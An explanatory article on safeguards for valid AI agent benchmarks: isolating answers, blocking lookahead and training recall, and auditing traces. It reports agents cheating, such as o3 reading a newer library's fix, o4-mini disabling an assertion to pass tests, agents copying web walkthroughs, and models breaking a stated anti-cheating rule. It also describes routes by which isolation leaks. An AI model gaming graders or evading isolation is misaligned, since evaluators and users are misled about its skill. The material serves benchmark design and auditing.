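# Safeguards for valid AI agent benchmarks: isolating the answers, blocking recall and keeping reproducible traces

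## What can make an AI agent's benchmark score misleading?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a trading interface. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that are scored automatically, and people treat the score as a measure of skill. Someone who reads that an agent solved 70% of the tasks on a software-repair benchmark will conclude that it is good at repairing software, and may buy it for that reason.

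That conclusion can be wrong even when everyone is honest. The agent may come across the answer in its working environment, the model may recall it from its training data, or the software that marks and records the work may mark it incorrectly. Benchmark builders have three main safeguards: keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, blocking information from after the date at which the agent is supposed to act, and saving a full record of each run so others can check it.

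### One run, from task to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, has 500 tasks. Each comes from an issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The projects' developers fixed these bugs long ago.

The harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. To start a run, it prepares a copy of the project from before the fix and gives the agent the bug report. The agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop around the model), which turns that text into actions. If the model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold runs the command and puts the file's contents into the model's next prompt. This loop repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the run reaches a limit.

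The grader, which can be a set of tests, a script or a model, then turns the agent's final output into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that SWE-bench Verified uses a test suite, and a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. The leaderboard score is the share of tasks passed. The trace is the full record of the run, including its inputs, model outputs, tool calls, tool results, file changes and grading.

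The terminology varies, and many papers call the scaffold a "harness". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) is one of them, and its main point is that a score measures the model and its scaffold together. On SWE-bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another.

A trading benchmark works the same way, with market history in place of a code project. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods of the US stock market: a rally, a slow decline and a crash. After every fifth market close, the harness builds a prompt from prices, indicators and headlines. The agent returns a list of orders, and the harness fills them at the next day's opening prices and deducts trading costs. When the period ends, the grader computes the scores from the saved record, without calling the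 model again. In a setup like this, the later prices serve as the answers in place of an answer file, and the harness has all of them on disk from the start.

### Answers in the environment

If a benchmark asks an agent to fix a real past bug, the agent may be able to look up the answer, because the fix is usually public. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation logs for runs where this had happened and found some successful cases, though they were rare. For example, OpenAI's model o3 had downloaded a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read how the developers had solved the problem. CAISI had left internet access on because agents needed it to install the packages a project depends on.

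Cutting the connection would not have blocked every way to find the answers. Git, which stores a project's version history in the project folder, may still hold changes made after the bug report. Anthropic's Opus 4 found one such change in the logs. It was to tests related to the bug Opus 4 was working on, but was not the fix itself. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, agents found one of the strings in a configuration file.

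These are all cases of solution contamination, in which an agent reaches information about the answer during a run that the evaluator intended to withhold. CAISI considers only the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because a score that comes from copying a fix doesn't measure repair skill in either case.

In the trading example, the score can be misleading even if the agent doesn't look for the answers. Many backtests (tests of a trading strategy on past data) match news to prices by calendar date. If a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, the strategy buys at that day's 16:00 price, from before the news. Wang measured the effect on 2026 data with a simple rule that bought a stock for one day after a headline reported good earnings or a raised outlook, and bet against it after a bad headline. With news matched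 by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline was held back until its publication time and trades were made at the next opening. The 178 headlines that came out after the close account for the difference.

This error is lookahead, the use of information that did not exist on the date at which the agent is supposed to be acting. Lookahead partly overlaps with solution contamination. Reading a future change in a project's version history is both. Reading a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle is only solution contamination, because the walkthrough contains the answer but the puzzle has no date attached.

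A model cannot have trained on a benchmark newer than itself, but solution contamination can still occur, because it happens during the run and depends on what the agent can reach that day. Suppose a model's training data ends in January. A user reports a bug in March, the developers fix it in April, and a benchmark includes it in June. In July, an agent using that model can read the April fix if it has internet access. Wang's headline rule uses no language model, so recall from training could not have affected its result, yet the leak still turned a loss into a profit.

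### Answers in the model's memory

Training contamination means that the model's training data included benchmark items or their outcomes. Blocking the agent's network access doesn't prevent this problem, because the model can recall the answers from training.

In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. One reason was that every frontier model it tested could reproduce, for at least some tasks, either the developers' original fix or exact details of the problem text. The company first noticed this problem in its own GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the bug report never explicitly asked for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name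 around version 4.1. The task was unfair because a competent programmer with only the bug report would probably have failed it, and this gave an advantage to any model that had seen the real fix.

A model that remembers price history can trade a past market well without analysing it. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, with no data in the prompt, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows of 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's knowledge cutoff, the approximate date after which its training data contains little or nothing, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an error range that includes zero.

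*Profit Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in trading. It ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, and all of them did significantly worse in the period after the model's cutoff. This evidence is less direct than Wang's quiz because a change in the market could also explain the drop, though the paper describes conditions in the two periods as comparable.

Finance researchers often use "look-ahead bias" for both what a model remembers from training and headlines it receives too early. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, defines the term as access to future information during training or evaluation. Grouping the two is reasonable, since both give the agent knowledge it could not have had on the day. The remedies differ because a harness can withhold a headline until its publication time but not what the model already knows.

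### Errors in grading and recording

An agent can also score points without having the answer. In one SWE-bench Verified task, an assertion (a line of code that stops the program when a condition does not hold) was failing when it should not have. The bug report suggested fixing the underlying logic, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion, and the tests passed. CAISI classes this as grader gaming, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task.

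Sometimes the grader is so loose that an agent can pass without doing anything. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent handles bookings for a simulated customer. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks because the grader checked for an unchanged booking database, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

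Grading errors can also push scores down. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined results for the same airline tasks on a public leaderboard, where a general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 points. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a way the benchmark's code recognised. The general scaffold often ended conversations differently, so only 51% of them were graded, and the harness recorded the rest as failures without an error message. When Liu graded the missing conversations under the same rule, the two scaffolds tied. Both the old and the new scores looked plausible. Much of the recovered credit came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so the corrected scores still reflect the loose grading that Zhu and colleagues exposed, though it applies to both scaffolds.

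In trading, a correctly calculated score can still be misleading, because most rankings use the return, and an agent can earn a good return just by holding stocks in a rising market. Wang split each return into the part that came from exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as growth stocks, and the part left over for stock picking, which investors call alpha. In 91 runs of six models, exposure accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

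The list of stocks an agent chooses from can also make its score misleading. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. Held in equal amounts through 2020, they returned 40.1%, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The list has lookahead built in, because whoever drew it up already knew which companies would stay large. An agent choosing from it at random in 2020 could therefore expect to beat the index.

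### Where the safeguards come from

The idea of keeping test material separate is as old as machine learning benchmarks. Highleyman (1962), in a *Bell System Technical Journal* paper on pattern-recognition machines, worked out how to divide a sample between designing a machine and testing it, and concluded that the test share should be at least as large as the design share. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that practitioners put test sets on the internet, even though statistical theory required keeping them locked away.

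A benchmark score can mislead when researchers choose new models after seeing earlier scores on the same test. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, compare two ways of scoring *k* models on the same *n* test items. If the researcher picks all the models in advance, the worst gap between test score and true performance grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If the researcher picks each model after seeing the earlier scores, the gap can grow as √(*k*/*n*). For 1,000 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, these formulas give a gap of under 3 percentage points in the first case and more than 30 in the second.

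Repeated submissions to the same test set can produce a high score without any skill. Someone could submit many random guessers for a yes-or-no problem, keep those that happened to score above half, and take the majority vote of their answers. The combined answers would score well on that test set but no better than chance on other data. The problem has been less severe in practice. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image test sets from scratch, every model lost accuracy, but the models that did better on the old sets still did better on the new ones.

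Agents make it even harder to keep test answers separate from the system being tested. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out that agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks and that a developer can program knowledge of them directly into the agent. Of the 33 benchmarks they examined, 17 had no held-out data (material withheld from the agent and from those who build or tune it) and no stated plan to add any. An agent with a command line can also try to find the answers itself, whereas an image classifier could benefit from them only if its designers had access.

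The rule about dates comes from finance. Banz and Breen (1986), in *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, chose share portfolios using a standard accounting database, then again using one built to be free of look-ahead and hindsight selection. The returns differed significantly, and so did the conclusions about the hypothesis they were testing. The remedy is point-in-time data, which S&P Capital IQ's *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (2015) describes as showing exactly what people knew and when they knew it. Language models add a further complication because their training data may include what happened next.

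Saving records is ordinary scientific practice. Kapoor and colleagues use the US National Academies' definition of reproducibility, under which a paper's code and data should be enough to reproduce its results. For agents, that data includes the trace, which also shows how an agent got its score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used an automated search of its logs, found a data leak in one scaffold and discarded that scaffold's results.

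### What each safeguard can fix

Evaluation isolation means keeping answers, hidden tests, grading code and other runs where the agent cannot read or change them. It is the defence against solution contamination. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, the harness collects the agent's files after the agent exits and grades them somewhere the agent never had access to. Isolation also defeats crude grader gaming. CAISI saw models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified to no effect, because the harness restores those files before grading. Isolation would not have stopped o4-mini, which changed code it was allowed to change.

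Builders can limit lookahead by filtering documents and prices by publication time, but this only controls what reaches the agent during the run. To keep the model from relying on memory, they can use events from after its knowledge cutoff, or masking, which replaces names, dates and other identifiers with neutral labels so that the model cannot match a case to what it remembers. Keeping tasks secret also helps keep them out of future training data.

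Traces can reveal these failures afterwards but don't prevent them. They sometimes also make it possible to repair the score, as Liu did from saved records without rerunning any agents.

These safeguards depend on a sound task and a sound grader. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says a checker should test exactly what the task states. The empty-response agent on the airline tasks would still score 38% with every safeguard in place, because it never saw the answers and had no use for memory, and a complete trace would only record that it did nothing.

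## How are the answers kept away from the agent?

Every benchmark task has parts the agent needs and parts that would give the answer away. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office chores such as managing calendars and email, splits each task into a prompt, a starting environment, a target state, a scoring rubric and a program that checks the result. The agent gets only the prompt and the environment. Isolation has to keep the other parts out of reach for the whole run, which takes some care because an agent with a command line can look almost anywhere.

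### The layers of isolation

The simplest protection is never to put the answers where the agent works. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions on the same project. For example, a reviewer may ask in the first session for an arbitrary piece of text in every export, and in the third session the agent passes only if it reproduces that text exactly. An agent that could read the hidden tests could copy the text from them instead of remembering it. Singh therefore runs each agent in a container, a closed-off file system with its own processes. The container holds the task's working folder and a read-only copy of the settings the agent needs to call its model, but not the hidden tests, reference solutions or session records.

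Some benchmarks can't move the secret material elsewhere, so they rely on permissions to protect it. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, gives an agent a running application and asks it to build a copy without seeing the source code, so the original has to run within the agent's reach. On Ubuntu, the agent works from an unprivileged user account and the original runs under a different one. The folders with the source code and tests are readable only by their owner. The harness deliberately leaves one opening, which is the accessibility service that screen readers use. The agent can use it to inspect the application's windows and buttons.

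Locked folders do not hide everything. In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.2 tried to read the original program's files and got permission errors. It then listed the running processes, which showed that the program was built with the WebKitGTK toolkit. This helped little, since the agent's copy passed 3.6% of the programmatic tests, but a process list can reveal more on another task.

Network rules stop the agent from downloading the fix. They can rarely cut the connection completely, because most agents call a model on someone else's servers, so the usual design blocks everything with a few exceptions. On Ubuntu, *RECREATIONWORLD* lets the agent's account reach only the local machine and the model's address. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also allows a list of package registries, the sites programmers install software libraries from. Cursor describes this as a best-effort control.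 Allowing registries is a problem because the agent could find a newer release of the project there with the bug already fixed.

Earlier runs can also leave behind notes, cached files or an agent's stored memories. Liang and colleagues start a new agent for every run. Singh gives each combination of model, random seed, memory system and project its own memory store, so that one memory system can't benefit from what another has saved. Earlier activity can lower a score too. Kapoor and colleagues found that WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often a user can post. If an agent does several posting tasks in a row, the later ones are more likely to fail.

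The grader's replies also give the agent information. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan et al., 2026) asks agents to design parts of computer hardware and measures the designs in simulators. It runs each challenge in three settings. With the full harness, the agent can submit repeated designs and gets a measurement of each. The second setting provides the simulator's source code, and the third provides only a written description of the workload. In the second and third settings, the first valid result ends the session, so the agent cannot use it to improve.

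One task shows how much repeated measurements can help an agent. GPT-5.5 had to speed up communication between eight processors. It tried an algorithm that needed fewer steps, but the simulator showed that it was about four times slower, so GPT-5.5 went back to the original approach and tuned it. Its sixth design took 10,188 cycles, compared with 15,775 for the first.

Across all 20 challenges, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.68 times the baseline performance with the full harness and 0.61 times with only the description. Losing the grader's replies explains only part of that drop, because the agent also lost the simulator. With the simulator's code but no repeated grading, it averaged 1.90 times the baseline. The replies are a legitimate part of ArchEval's full-harness setting, but they would be a leak on a benchmark meant to test judgement without trial and error.

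### A repair task from start to finish

In an invented but typical case, a Python library for handling dates crashes on 29 February, a user reports the bug in March, and the developers fix it in April. According to Epoch AI, a SWE-bench Verified task of this kind comes with the developers' fix, the new or changed tests that accompanied it, and two lists of tests to run: those that failed because of the bug and those that already passed. The fix and the new tests have to stay hidden from the agent.

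The harness starts from an image, a saved file system from which it can launch any number of identical containers. Epoch AI explains that each SWE-bench task has its own image, which contains the project as it was just before the developers merged the fix. The network is on while the image is built so that the project's dependencies can be downloaded, but the agent has not started yet and sees nothing. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the tests later run with networking off, so the build has to install everything they need.

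**Removing later history.** The April fix is most likely to remain in the project's Git history. A copy of the project made today includes all branches and tags to date, and switching back to the March version changes only the visible files. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this problem in the public containers of SWE-bench Pro, where common commands such as `git log -p` can show changes made after the bug report.

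One way to keep the agent from finding answers in the Git history is to remove that history. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with the bugs that maintainers fix, allows no original history in any image, so each build ends by creating a fresh repository. Cursor also starts the agent with a single-commit repository, and restores the real history only for scoring. This method is thorough but has side effects. Some projects get their version number from Git tags, so the build has to set the number manually. The agent also loses the old commits that a programmer would read to find out why a line of code is there.

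The company Superconductor keeps the history up to the starting version and removes the rest: links to remote copies, other branches and tags, the log of earlier positions, and stored objects that nothing points to. Keeping this history is closer to real work, but it leaves more places to clean, and if one is missed, the agent can still read the fix.

**Removing stray files.** The build can also leave solution files outside Git. If another package depends on the date library, the installer may fetch a recent release that contains the April fix. Even if the image is clean, rebuilding it later may install a newer release of any package whose version is loosely specified. *PROBE* has a build rule about this. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* rejects any image whose build leaves a new folder in the workspace.

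The harness launches a new container, sets up the agent's account and checks that this account cannot access the hidden material. Then it starts the agent. The agent can see the bug report, the March code, the existing tests and the installed packages. It can edit and run any of the project's code, but it cannot see the fix, the new tests, the grading script or other agents' attempts.

**Freezing the submission.** When the agent finishes, the harness stops every process the agent started and locks the submitted files, as in *RECREATIONWORLD*, so the agent can no longer see or do anything. Without this step, a background program could keep editing the code, or wait for the hidden tests to arrive and read them.

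The harness takes only the agent's patch (the differences between the original and edited files) and applies it to a clean copy of the March project in another container. It then adds the hidden tests and runs both lists. If the agent tampered with the test software in its own container, the change doesn't affect the grading. Singh also scores the patch outside the agent's container, but that container has no Python, so the agent can't test its work before submitting. This makes the agents weaker than ordinary coding agents, but it affects every memory system in the comparison equally.

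Even with all these steps, the tests have to run the submitted code, so a patch containing code meant to interfere with the tests will enter the grading container. Someone has to read the patch to catch it.

### Why a written rule is not enough

Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, a set of 41 kinds of electrical engineering problem, argues that isolation must be "structural rather than instructional". An agent that can browse the file system may find the grader and check its own answers against it. A written ban would be much easier to set up, but nothing compels the agent to obey it.

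If a written ban is all that keeps an agent from the answers, the score measures obedience as well as skill, and a weaker model that ignores the rule can outrank a better one that follows it. An agent may also find the answer by accident. Reading the project's history is a normal way to start on a bug, and the fix could be the first thing it finds. CAISI's logs, described earlier, show that agents do reach such material when it is available.

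Singh's first DreamBench-SWE runs did not use containers, and an audit found that agents could read files outside the task folder. A second model, which works on the stored memories between sessions, could run from the benchmark's main folder, where the hidden tests and solutions were. Singh set the first results aside and reran the experiment in containers. The access alone was reason enough to do this, because it is very hard to prove afterwards that no agent used the answers.

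If the new harness can't set up the container, it records an isolation failure instead of running the agent unprotected. *RECREATIONWORLD* likewise voids a run when an isolation check fails. Voiding the run is better than keeping the score, which could give credit for a copied answer, or scoring it zero, which would penalize the model for a broken firewall.

Voiding runs makes it tempting to repeat them until the result looks good. To prevent this, Trashchenkov repeats a run only when the infrastructure failed, not when the agent gave a poor answer. He also records the number of attempts for each result and reports the benchmark's scores with and without the repeats.

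### Testing the boundary with a marker file

A harness with all these layers can still leak the answers through one overlooked setting. To check for leaks, the evaluator plants a file with a distinctive string beside the hidden answers, starts a container exactly as for a real run, and tries to read the file from inside. The test passes if the attempt fails and the agent can still do its ordinary work. The second condition is needed because a broken container would also block the read.

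Singh ran three such tests, and all passed. The agent and the memory-processing model could not reach the planted file, and the agent's container showed no trace of the hidden tests or solutions. Before every run, *RECREATIONWORLD* similarly checks, from the same account the agent will use, that the protected folders are unreadable and the workspace is writable. On Windows it also checks that the model's address is still reachable and that the firewall blocks an outside address, if it has a suitable one to try.

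The string must be one that could not appear anywhere else. Singh also scanned the result files for text from the hidden material, and the scanner flagged phrases such as "1-based", which were also in the task text that agents were allowed to read. A closer check found no reads of hidden files.

DreamBench-SWE provides another, indirect check. The required texts are arbitrary, so an agent with no memory should almost never pass unless it can find them on disk. In the main experiment, agents without memory passed 21 of 180 attempts, but 18 of those passes were in two task categories that turned out not to need memory. That leaves 3 passes in 162 attempts, roughly what we would expect if the answers were out of reach.

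A marker test detects leaks only along the path it checks. It would have missed the process list that revealed WebKitGTK, and a pass is weak evidence that the setup will still be safe next month. Singh points out that the answers are still on the host machine, so sharing a folder with the container for debugging could expose them again.

### The limits that builders state

The four benchmarks differ in what they protect and in what they admit they can't.

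| Benchmark | Main barrier | Limits its builders state |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBench-SWE, by Singh | A container without the hidden files | The network stays open for calls to the model; only a prompt tells the agent not to use it for anything else |
| *RECREATIONWORLD* | Separate accounts, permissions and network rules | On Android, an agent could in principle extract the installed original, and no verified network filter is in place; on Ubuntu, an agent that gained higher privileges could escape the network rule; on the web, the page's own code is visible |
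| ArchEval, by Wang and colleagues | A grader in its own container, which the agent reaches through a few fixed commands | Agents can still overfit to the grader's replies, exploit a badly chosen metric or submit the starter files |
| Power Systems Agent Benchmark, by Trashchenkov | Tasks without answer keys, run in a folder away from the benchmark's code | A determined search of the whole file system could still find the grader |

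The Power Systems design does not fully meet its own principle, because moving the task to another folder removes the easy routes to the grader but leaves the grader on the same machine. Trashchenkov acknowledges this and recommends containers for competitive use. The open network is a smaller problem for DreamBench-SWE than it would be for a public bug, because the required texts are new and random and nobody has published a fix.

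On the web tasks, *RECREATIONWORLD* cannot hide the page's code because a browser has to receive it. The benchmark checks submissions for copied code instead and caps the score at 10% when it finds a bulk copy. At least one agent got past the check by transforming the copied material first.

Isolating the answers more strictly would not help with the problems Wang and colleagues list, because the agent causes them through the channel it is supposed to use. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the starter file unchanged on two of six programming tasks without simulator access. The evaluators found this by comparing the files byte for byte.

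### Holding data back from developers

Developers can also tune their agents to a benchmark, on purpose or not, which Kapoor and colleagues consider a more serious problem than training contamination. The usual remedy is held-out data, and they argue that what to hold out depends on how general the developers claim the agent is.

| What the agent claims to do | What the benchmark should hold out | Benchmarks that do so or plan to |
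|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as US school maths problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights after the website's layout changes | Examples from different conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 3 |

Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks met the standard, although Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for a stated plan to add the right data. They often had to guess which level a benchmark was designed for, so the split between rows is approximate.

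The main example is STeP, which led the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for instance, STeP adds `/user/` and the name to the web address. This was reasonable because the developers aimed to solve a known set of tasks. But a company choosing an agent for its own websites would learn little from the score, since the procedure fails as soon as a site changes its addresses. If a held-out set had included unfamiliar websites, these procedures would have been useless on them and STeP would have scored lower.

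Kapoor and colleagues make benchmark builders responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one benchmark without shortcuts is easier than checking every agent for them. They also advise keeping the test set secret, though this prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in the tasks.

Trashchenkov's partial solution is to publish a program that generates held-out problems by randomly changing the numbers in public ones, such as the load on a network or the location of a fault. A private number, called a seed, determines all the random choices. Anyone can inspect how the program makes the problems, but only the holder of the seed knows which ones an agent will face. In a trial, the reference solver solved all 328 generated problems. Three agents then did at least as well on new problems as on the public ones, so there was no sign that they had memorised the public set.

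By the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, though, changing the numbers in a familiar problem only produces more examples of the same kind. Success on them can support a claim that an agent handles these 41 kinds of problem, but not that it is good at power engineering in general.

### How repeated submissions reveal a hidden test

Repeated submissions can also reveal the answers to a secret test set. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the website returns only the number of correct answers. A developer answers "no" to everything and scores 46. Changing the first answer to "yes" raises the score to 47, so the first answer must be "yes". The developer can repeat this for each question and get the complete answer key within 100 submissions, without seeing any of the questions.

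Agent tasks rarely have yes-or-no answers, but the same thing happens with them more slowly. A developer changes the agent's prompt, sees the score rise by two points and keeps the change. Some of these changes make the agent better in general, while others only suit the hidden tasks or raise the score by luck. After many rounds, a lot of the gain comes from the second kind, which is why the gap that Hardt and Recht calculated grows so much faster when each new model depends on earlier scores.

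Results for individual tasks reveal answers much faster. Trashchenkov publishes only overall results for held-out problems, because an agent's solution or the grader's report on a single problem would disclose that problem's answer. Overall scores still leak answers, as the yes-or-no example shows, so a benchmark also has to limit submissions or replace its problems. A generator makes replacing them easy. Once the seed for a round is public, anyone can regenerate that round's problems, so the next leaderboard needs a new seed.

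## How often do agents still reach the answers, and how much does it raise scores?

Several groups have checked saved runs to see how often agents reach the answers. Their figures range from under 1% of all runs to about two thirds of passing runs. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each group counted, and even an accurate count doesn't show how far the score would fall if agents couldn't reach the answers.

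### CAISI's search through old logs

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so three language models reviewed each one, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The models were given the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating on that benchmark. Each gave a confidence from 1 to 10 that the agent had cheated, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was 5 or more. People then checked every case in which the cheating had worked.

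On Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles, only GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) succeeded by finding an answer or a walkthrough online, which happened in 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model attempted 498 tasks once, o3 passed two by reading a newer version of the code (0.1% of the logs). Another five passes (0.2%) came from o4-mini gaming the grader by removing checks from the code or adding logic that only suited the tests.

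The highest figure, 4.8%, came from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, and this was also grader gaming. The agent had to exploit one known vulnerability in a server, but the grader checked only for the effect, such as the server no longer responding. Several models got the same effect with a generic attack that overloaded the server. They often found the loopholes in the same few tasks.

CAISI treats all these figures as lower bounds because the reviewers can miss cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, some of them in most of their attempts, and none guessed right. Others edited their own copy of the target's code, which had no effect on the real server. So successful cheating was rare partly because the tasks were hard to cheat on.

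CAISI then changed how it runs its tests. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, coding tests now run fully offline, while agents in cybersecurity tests can install packages and visit a list of approved sites. CAISI also rewrote rules that had been too vague or too strict. The old CVE-Bench prompt banned agents from looking up any further information about the vulnerability. The new one lets them download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not published analyses or attack code. Models can still gain by ignoring the rules unless someone enforces them, so CAISI suggests discarding the offending runs if there are few, and adding a model to the grader to fail them automatically if there are many.

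### Measuring the effect on a score

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, present an audit method called HackDetect, which looks for three things in the record of a run:

- **Exposure:** the benchmark left something within reach that could raise the score without the intended skill, such as a public solution or a readable hidden test.
- **Use:** the agent made use of it.
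- **Misleading credit:** the grader rewarded the result, so the score overstates the agent's skill.

A language model judges each suspicious event and must cite the exact place in the record that supports its judgement. If an agent opens a hidden file but submits its own work, HackDetect doesn't count the run. It counts a run in which the grader gives full marks to an empty file, even though the agent exploited nothing, so its totals include bad graders as well as leaked answers.

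If there is a fair score to compare with, Shao and colleagues also calculate a gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. Suppose an agent passes 8 of 10 repair tasks but copies the published fix on 4 of those 8. The evaluator removes the fixes and reruns those 4 tasks, and the agent passes 2. S_exploit is 0.8, S_intended is 0.6, and G is 0.2.

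Striking out the 4 copied passes without rerunning anything would take less work, but it would overstate the gain from copying. The score would be 0.4 and the gain would appear to be 0.4, twice the true figure, because this method assumes the agent could not have solved any of the tasks it copied.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. They found misleading credit in 67.0% of the traces from Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of science problems, and in 66.7% of those from AutoLab, a benchmark of optimisation and research tasks. On Frontier Science, the agents mostly found the paper a problem came from and copied its solution. One AutoLab task asked for an efficient sorting network and mentioned a publicly documented best design, which the agent submitted for full marks.

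Apart from those two, no benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and several had no cases. Frontier Science accounted for 331 of the 431 positive traces, and without it the overall rate would be about 5%. Even that isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general, because for five of the benchmarks Shao and colleagues audited only traces that already looked suspicious.

They could calculate G in just five cases, where it ranged from 0.447 to 1.00:

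| Case | What raised the score | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, grading | A loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | The grader's replies gave away the target | 0.835 |
| A test built on MLS-Bench | The order of the variables revealed which one caused which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent copied from the source paper | 0.447 |

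These numbers show how bad a leak can be, but they don't measure the typical effect. EdgeBench's builders found their two cases while making the benchmark, and Shao and colleagues set up the MLS-Bench case on purpose. Only the Frontier Science figure measures copying in ordinary runs. Runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others 0.403. Copying may not explain the whole difference, since agents that search persistently may also reason more carefully.

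### Twenty-two models on the same puzzles

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured cheating in a controlled experiment. They ran 22 models from seven providers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench puzzles, using the same scaffold for every model. The agents had a command line and tools for searching and reading the web. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts, which produced 1,518 traces. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every trace, and a person settled the cases where the two still disagreed.

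With no instruction about cheating, the agents passed 41.5% of their attempts. Of those 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, so the agents legitimately solved 26.1% of their attempts. In nearly all the cheating attempts, the agent searched the web for a published solution. A few agents looked for the answer in their own working environment. Every model tried to cheat at least once except an older DeepSeek model, which didn't pass any puzzles.

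The other two prompts forbade cheating. The standard one told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe one added that the evaluation was monitored, listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Prompt | Attempts with any cheating | Passes that involved cheating | All passes | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
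| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

(The standard row leaves out Grok 4.20, which stopped almost at once on most puzzles under that prompt.)

The last column shows that agents solved more puzzles properly when fewer of them cheated, so they had been copying answers to some puzzles that they could solve. In the clearest case, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without an instruction, 11 of them by cheating, and passed 20 under the standard prompt without cheating on any. That is 12 more legitimate solutions, while two runs of the same model can differ by only about four puzzles through luck.

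Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole difference between 41.5% and 26.1%, about 15 percentage points, to cheating. This is the same calculation as striking out the copied passes in the example above, and it probably overstates the inflation. The severe prompt gives a better estimate of what the models can do without the shortcut. With that prompt, they solved 34.4% legitimately, which puts the inflation nearer 7 points. This figure is still rough, because some agents kept cheating and the prompt may have discouraged others from legitimate searches.

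Models also vary widely around the average. Without an instruction, GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles, only 2 of them legitimately, while GPT-5.5 passed 19, 15 of them legitimately. GPT-5.5 therefore has about twice as many raw passes as GPT-5.4 but more than seven times as many legitimate solutions.

### How far instructions help

The severe prompt cut the number of cheated passes from 78 to 11 with almost no downside, though eight models still had at least one cheated pass. The prompts reduced web searches from 161 attempts to 25, but attempts in which agents searched their own environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their environment this way under the severe prompt but not when they had no instruction. In seven attempts under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

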